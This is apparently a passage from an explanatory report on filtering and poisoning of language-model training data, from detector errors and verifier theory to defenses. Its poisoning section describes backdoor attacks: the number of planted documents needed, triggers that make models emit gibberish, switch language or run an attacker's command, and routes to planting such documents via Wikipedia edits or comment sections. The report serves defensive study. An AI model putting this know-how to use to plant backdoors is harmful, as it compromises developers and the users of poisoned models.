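If people wrote 65% of those 9.7 billion documents, a 1% false positive rate removes 63 million human-written documents. These errors are not random; if they were, losing 1% would matter little. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier findings that detectors flag text by non-native English writers more often, and that professional editing changes how often a manuscript is flagged.

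*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one likely reason detectors mistake human text for machine text. People and models share many stock phrases, and a score averaged over the whole text gives these phrases most of the weight, so a person who writes mostly in set phrases can be mistaken for a machine. Human and machine text differ mainly in their surprising words. At the least predictable 15% of positions, the words in machine text were 9.7 times as probable as those in human text, compared with 1.4 times at highly predictable positions.

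Ordinary cleaning rules have similar side effects. A filter that requires a page to look at least 65% English can remove dialect writing and pages that mix languages, and a quality classifier gives low scores to good pages that do not resemble its reference set.

Suppose a dialect accounts for 0.1% of human pages and a filter removes 30% of the dialect's pages. Even if the dialect's pages lie ten standard deviations from the rest on some measurement, the filter shifts the overall mean by only 0.003 standard deviations. But a language model trained on the filtered pages has 30% less text for learning the dialect, and pages in other dialects cannot fully replace what was removed.

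A filter is more likely to remove every copy of a fact when its errors are clustered. If a local fact appears on three pages and the filter removes each page independently with probability 30%, it removes all three with probability 2.7%. If the same writer or site produced all three, the filter may well keep or remove them together, and the probability of losing all three can approach 30%.

### When filtering provably helps

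Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved a benefit for models that learn from images and their captions. In their setting, a share 1 − ε of n pairs match, and the other captions belong to random images. Training on everything gives an error of order

1/((1 − ε)√n).

The method trains a first model on half of the data, uses it to score how well the pairs in the other half match, and trains a second model on the high-scoring pairs. When most pairs match, the error falls to order 1/√((1 − ε)n), the same as if someone had labelled every bad pair. When only 25% of pairs match, training without a filter needs about 16 times as much data as it would if all pairs matched, and a perfect filter reduces this to four times.

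When the share of clean pairs is very small, the error no longer depends on it. The filter can then do better than removing every bad pair, because some random captions happen to fit their images and are useful for training.

The proof requires linear models, Gaussian noise, a well-chosen threshold and a number of pairs that grows as 1/(1 − ε)². Most importantly, it assumes that the mismatches are random. Such mismatches add noise without biasing the model, so even the unfiltered error goes to zero with enough data. Machine-written text has consistent patterns, so the theorem does not cover it. Pareek and colleagues also warn that filtering can favor some groups in the data over others.

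A verifier checks whether an example is correct, regardless of who wrote it, for instance by running a program or comparing an answer with a known solution. It can therefore reject a false statement written in an ordinary style and keep a true one that a model wrote.

Feng and colleagues studied a classification problem in which a model supplies the labels and gets a share p of them wrong. The verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. In the limit of unlimited data, a simple linear classifier trained on what remains becomes perfect if p is below

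1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and learns exactly the wrong answers if p is above it. This breakdown point is the value of p at which correct and wrong labels are equally common after filtering, or pψ = (1 − p)φ. Without a verifier it is 1/2. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 3/4. The theorem assumes that the verifier's decisions on different examples are independent.

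With limited data, the change is more gradual. Feng and colleagues trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, then used it to generate more training examples. A new model trained on ten million unverified examples did worse than the original, which was trained on 200,000 correct ones. Keeping only the correct examples nearly doubled the accuracy.

A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In one test, Llama 2 wrote news summaries and the stronger Llama 3 chose which to keep. Llama 3's selection did little better than random, and Llama 2's own selection worked better. The formula helps explain this because it depends only on how much more often a verifier keeps good examples than bad ones, and a model can write better summaries without being good at this selection.

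The gains may also not last. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyzed linear regression in which each new model trains only on the previous model's output, after a verifier has rejected examples too far from its own estimate. In the first round, filtering reduces random error but adds some of the verifier's bias, so the new model is better than the old one if the verifier is accurate enough. With more rounds and growing samples, however, the models converge to the verifier's estimate, and the information in the original human data fades.

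A quality classifier could have a similar effect on web text if developers used the same one for every new corpus. New human-written text would weaken this effect, but the classifier would filter that text too.

Yi and colleagues trained a model to draw handwritten digits using 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier, trained on 60,000 real images, rated most realistic. Without the verifier, the images became far worse. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the final model trained with the verifier scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. They attribute part of the remaining gap to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that were hardest for the model to draw.

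## Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

An attacker can plant documents in a language model's training data to create a backdoor, a behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Poisoning experiments show that, for at least one simple behavior, the number of documents needed hardly depends on the size of the corpus. This seems to contradict the bounds on average error. If a filter leaves one bad document in every million, ε is almost zero, and the bounds imply almost no damage.

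### The experiment with 72 models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of these models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus. The backdoor was easy to measure because the model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

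The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. It failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

Model size and corpus size grew together in these runs, so the researchers also varied the amount of clean text separately. They trained models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half or double the usual number of tokens, and the attack worked about equally well. In another test, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of planted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of them switched about equally often.

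Fine-tuning gave a similar result. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to switch language more than 80% of the time. A curve the researchers fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number of planted examples needed by only about a sixth.

The number of planted examples needed is constant only if the training procedure stays the same. When the researchers raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo 16-fold, the number fell from 90 to 20. Packing many planted examples into the same batch increased the number needed, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on them.

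Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples had been distributed. Fine-tuning Pythia to answer German questions in English almost eliminated the backdoor, but this test favored the defender because the fine-tuning directly targeted the planted behavior.

### Why the theorems still hold

At 1,000 tokens per document, 260 billion tokens are 260 million documents, so 250 planted documents give an ε of about one in a million. For a model that fits its data exactly, contamination then adds at most 0.000001 nats to the loss on a clean document. Real models do not fit exactly, but the measured effect was also small, with a poisoned Pythia model's accuracy on eight standard tests within one percentage point of the original's.

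Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give another reason to expect little average damage. The slope of the clean loss is zero at the best parameters for clean data, so if contamination moves the parameters by order ε, the clean loss rises only by order ε². They proved this for smooth losses with a well-defined optimum. In their pretraining runs, which used much larger shares of poison, perplexity rose as a non-integer power of ε. They suggest that rare but influential examples break the smoothness assumption.

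An average over clean documents says almost nothing about a phrase that clean documents never contain. Suppose a fraction p of clean documents and a fraction q of planted documents contain the phrase. Among all documents with the phrase, the planted share is

εq/(εq + (1 − ε)p).

If p is zero, this equals 1 for any ε above zero.

The next table compares two corpora, one with 12 million clean documents and the other with 260 million. Each also contains 250 planted documents that continue with gibberish. The table counts one next token per document.

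| Text so far | Ordinary next tokens, smaller corpus | Ordinary next tokens, larger corpus | Gibberish next tokens, either corpus | Gibberish share, smaller corpus | Gibberish share, larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 12,000,000 | 260,000,000 | 250 | 0.002% | 0.0001% |
| A phrase in one clean document per thousand | 12,000 | 260,000 | 250 | 2% | 0.1% |
| A phrase in one clean document per million | 12 | 260 | 250 | 95% | 49% |
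| A phrase in no clean document | 0 | 0 | 250 | 100% | 100% |

The theorems bound errors averaged as in the first row, but a backdoor depends on the last row, where the contamination share is 100%. That exceeds the breakdown point of any useful estimator. The corpus contains no evidence of what a person would write after the trigger phrase, so robust statistics cannot recover that text.

The middle rows suggest a limit to the fixed-number result. If the trigger is a phrase that people use, a larger corpus will contain more clean examples of it, so the attacker has to plant more documents to keep the same share of the phrase's occurrences.

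Filtering algorithms from robust statistics have little chance of finding so few documents. If planted points make up a fraction ε = 0.000001 of the data and lie D standard deviations from the mean in some direction, they increase the variance in that direction by only εD² times its original value. They must lie 1,000 standard deviations away to double it. The filter can leave in closer points because they barely affect the mean.

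Poisoning works with 250 documents but not with 100 because a neural network needs repeated training steps to learn the association between the trigger and gibberish. The network also generalizes from other contexts, where ordinary text nearly always continues as ordinary text. The threshold therefore depends on how quickly the network learns. Counting alone does not explain it, since with a single planted document, gibberish would already make up 100% of the text that follows the trigger.

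Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a small model of this learning. A trigger shifts an input by α in some direction. A linear classifier tilts toward that direction in proportion to εα, where ε is the planted share, and an input with the trigger lies α further along it, so the total effect is of order εα². A neuron that learns to detect the trigger by squaring the input's component in that direction has an effect of order εα⁴. If ε falls by a factor of 100, keeping the same effect requires a trigger ten times stronger for the linear classifier but only 3.2 times stronger for the neuron. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by an amount of order ε². The result helps explain why small shares are dangerous, but it does not predict a constant number of documents, because the trigger still has to grow stronger as ε falls.

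### How the number depends on the behavior

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a behavior that is harder to learn than writing gibberish. They wanted a model that operates a computer to run an attacker's command when it encounters a trigger, and to keep doing so after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

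With 250 planted documents, none of the models produced the command. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4%. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the larger models also had larger corpora, so these results cannot show whether the number or the share of planted documents matters for this behavior. When planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with the more effective of two triggers. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

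*SilentCall* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, also found a threshold set by the number of examples, but a much higher one than Souly and colleagues found. It describes 161 runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model use software tools in hidden ways. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. It became common at about 1,000 examples and above.

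Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt requesting a list included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then trained a new model on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, whose prompts included other names or no name. It gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

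When every training example contains both the name and a request for numbers, there is no way to tell from the data which of the two goes with German. Adding ordinary lists makes this clear, because it reduces the planted share of the whole dataset from 100% to about 5% while the share among requests that mention Michael stays at 100%. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of documents by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The experiment relied on a teacher and student that started from the same model, but Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without a teacher when fine-tuning on old-fashioned bird names.

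### How much public text an attacker could alter

Earlier work measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training corpus for models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were fine-tuned into chatbots. These made the model write gibberish, reveal its prompt, or favor one product or false claim over an alternative. The fourth, which aimed to disable safety training, did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted when only 0.001% of the corpus was poisoned.

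All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the results could not separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from that of the number of poisoned documents. At that size, 0.001% is a million tokens, about twice the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Forecasts based on the two measures differ greatly for a larger corpus. In *Olmo 3*'s final mix, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, whereas 420,000 tokens would be only 0.000007%.

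To judge whether an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the training data, Zhang and colleagues used an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before it is copied for public download. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the text in the corpus they considered, so an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of the corpus. If an attack needs only a few hundred documents, the attacker needs far less access than this.

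*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined comment sections instead. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages survived filtering. Multiplying the three gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page puts a comment into the corpus, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The researchers simulated the comments in saved copies of pages and assumed that an attacker could post on every page with comments. Moderators and spam filters on real sites would raise the number of pages needed.

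They also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favored one company over a rival. The comments shifted the models' preferences, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more vulnerable. One possible reason is that companies such as Boeing and Airbus appear in much more other text than a rare trigger does.

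*Anti-AI in the Wild* found a page of random nonsense, intended to disrupt AI crawlers, in the FineWeb corpus. The page's presence does not show that it changed any model. A chatbot repeating a planted claim would also be weak evidence of poisoning, because many chatbots search the web as they answer and may have found the claim there. Training the same model with and without the planted pages would give better evidence.

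### Certificates from voting

Some defenses guarantee that a limited number of planted documents cannot change a particular prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the simplest:

1. Divide the training data into k parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself.
2. Train one model on each part, separately from the others.
3. For each input, let the k models vote and return the most common answer.

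Each planted document enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 751 of 1,001 models vote for one answer and 250 for another. If an attacker adds 250 documents and switches 250 votes to the second answer, the result is 501 to 500 and the answer stays the same. In general, the vote can withstand as many planted documents as half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. The guarantee needs no assumption about the planted documents or their share of the data.

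Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images on the simple task of recognizing handwritten digits. For small color photographs, the number was only nine. A harder task needs more data per model, so the training set splits into fewer parts and fewer models vote.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

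For language models, the main drawback is that each model trains on less data. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Splitting the final mix of *Olmo 3* among 501 models gives each about 11.8 billion tokens, enough for roughly 590 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training 501 models with 13 billion parameters each would require 130 trillion tokens, 22 times the size of that mix, and 501 times the computation of training one. Every answer would also require running all 501 models. Withstanding the 50,000 documents in some of the experiments by Hu and colleagues would take at least 100,001 models.

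The guarantee is weaker for free text because several continuations are often reasonable. If 200 models choose one next word and 175 choose another, the lead of 25 protects against only 12 poisoned documents. Changing a single word may change the rest of the answer.

A much better defense of this kind may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer correctly, a dataset of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Voting reaches this limit up to a constant factor, because N examples can be divided into N/n parts that are each large enough to learn from. The number of poisoned examples it can withstand therefore grows with the corpus, whereas ordinary training in the experiments of Souly and colleagues failed at about the same number at every corpus size.

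### When a prediction can be guaranteed correct

A prediction that poisoning can't change may still be wrong, as with a model that always answers "no". Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) therefore studied guarantees of correctness in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. Their learner gives a number ε with each prediction, which is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has altered at most a share ε of the data. This holds even if the attacker chose the input in advance and aimed every change at it. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows a set of candidate rules that includes the true one.

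Suppose the true rule answers "yes" above some cutoff, and the data are 1,000 evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 whose labels change from "no" to "yes" at 0.5. If an attacker may have altered 1% of them, the true cutoff could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.51, because any cutoff in that range misclassifies at most ten points. The learner can guarantee its answers for inputs outside the range, where all these rules agree. Balcan and colleagues proved that essentially no learner can give a guarantee where such low-error rules disagree, which in this example is inside the range.

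The same reasoning applies to a rare trigger phrase. A rule that produces gibberish after the phrase fits every document, while a rule that continues normally fails on only 250 of 260 million. If a developer must allow for one planted document in a million, both rules remain possible and no guarantee covers what the model does after the phrase. The developer could exclude the first rule by assuming that gibberish should never follow an unfamiliar phrase, but that assumption would have to come from outside the data.

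Balcan and colleagues check whether the candidate rules agree on an input by retraining. For each possible answer, they add copies of the input with that answer to the data and train again. Doing this for a language model would require new training runs for every question.

Developers can also look for the trigger itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compared how many planted examples an attacker needs with how many labelled examples a defender needs to learn the trigger. The triggers required up to ten strings to appear together. On a scale where each step roughly triples the sample, the typical numbers were equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. So if a model can learn a trigger from a few examples, a defender can too. But the defender must first obtain labelled examples, and a random sample of a million documents from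 a corpus of 260 million would contain on average only one of the 250 planted ones.
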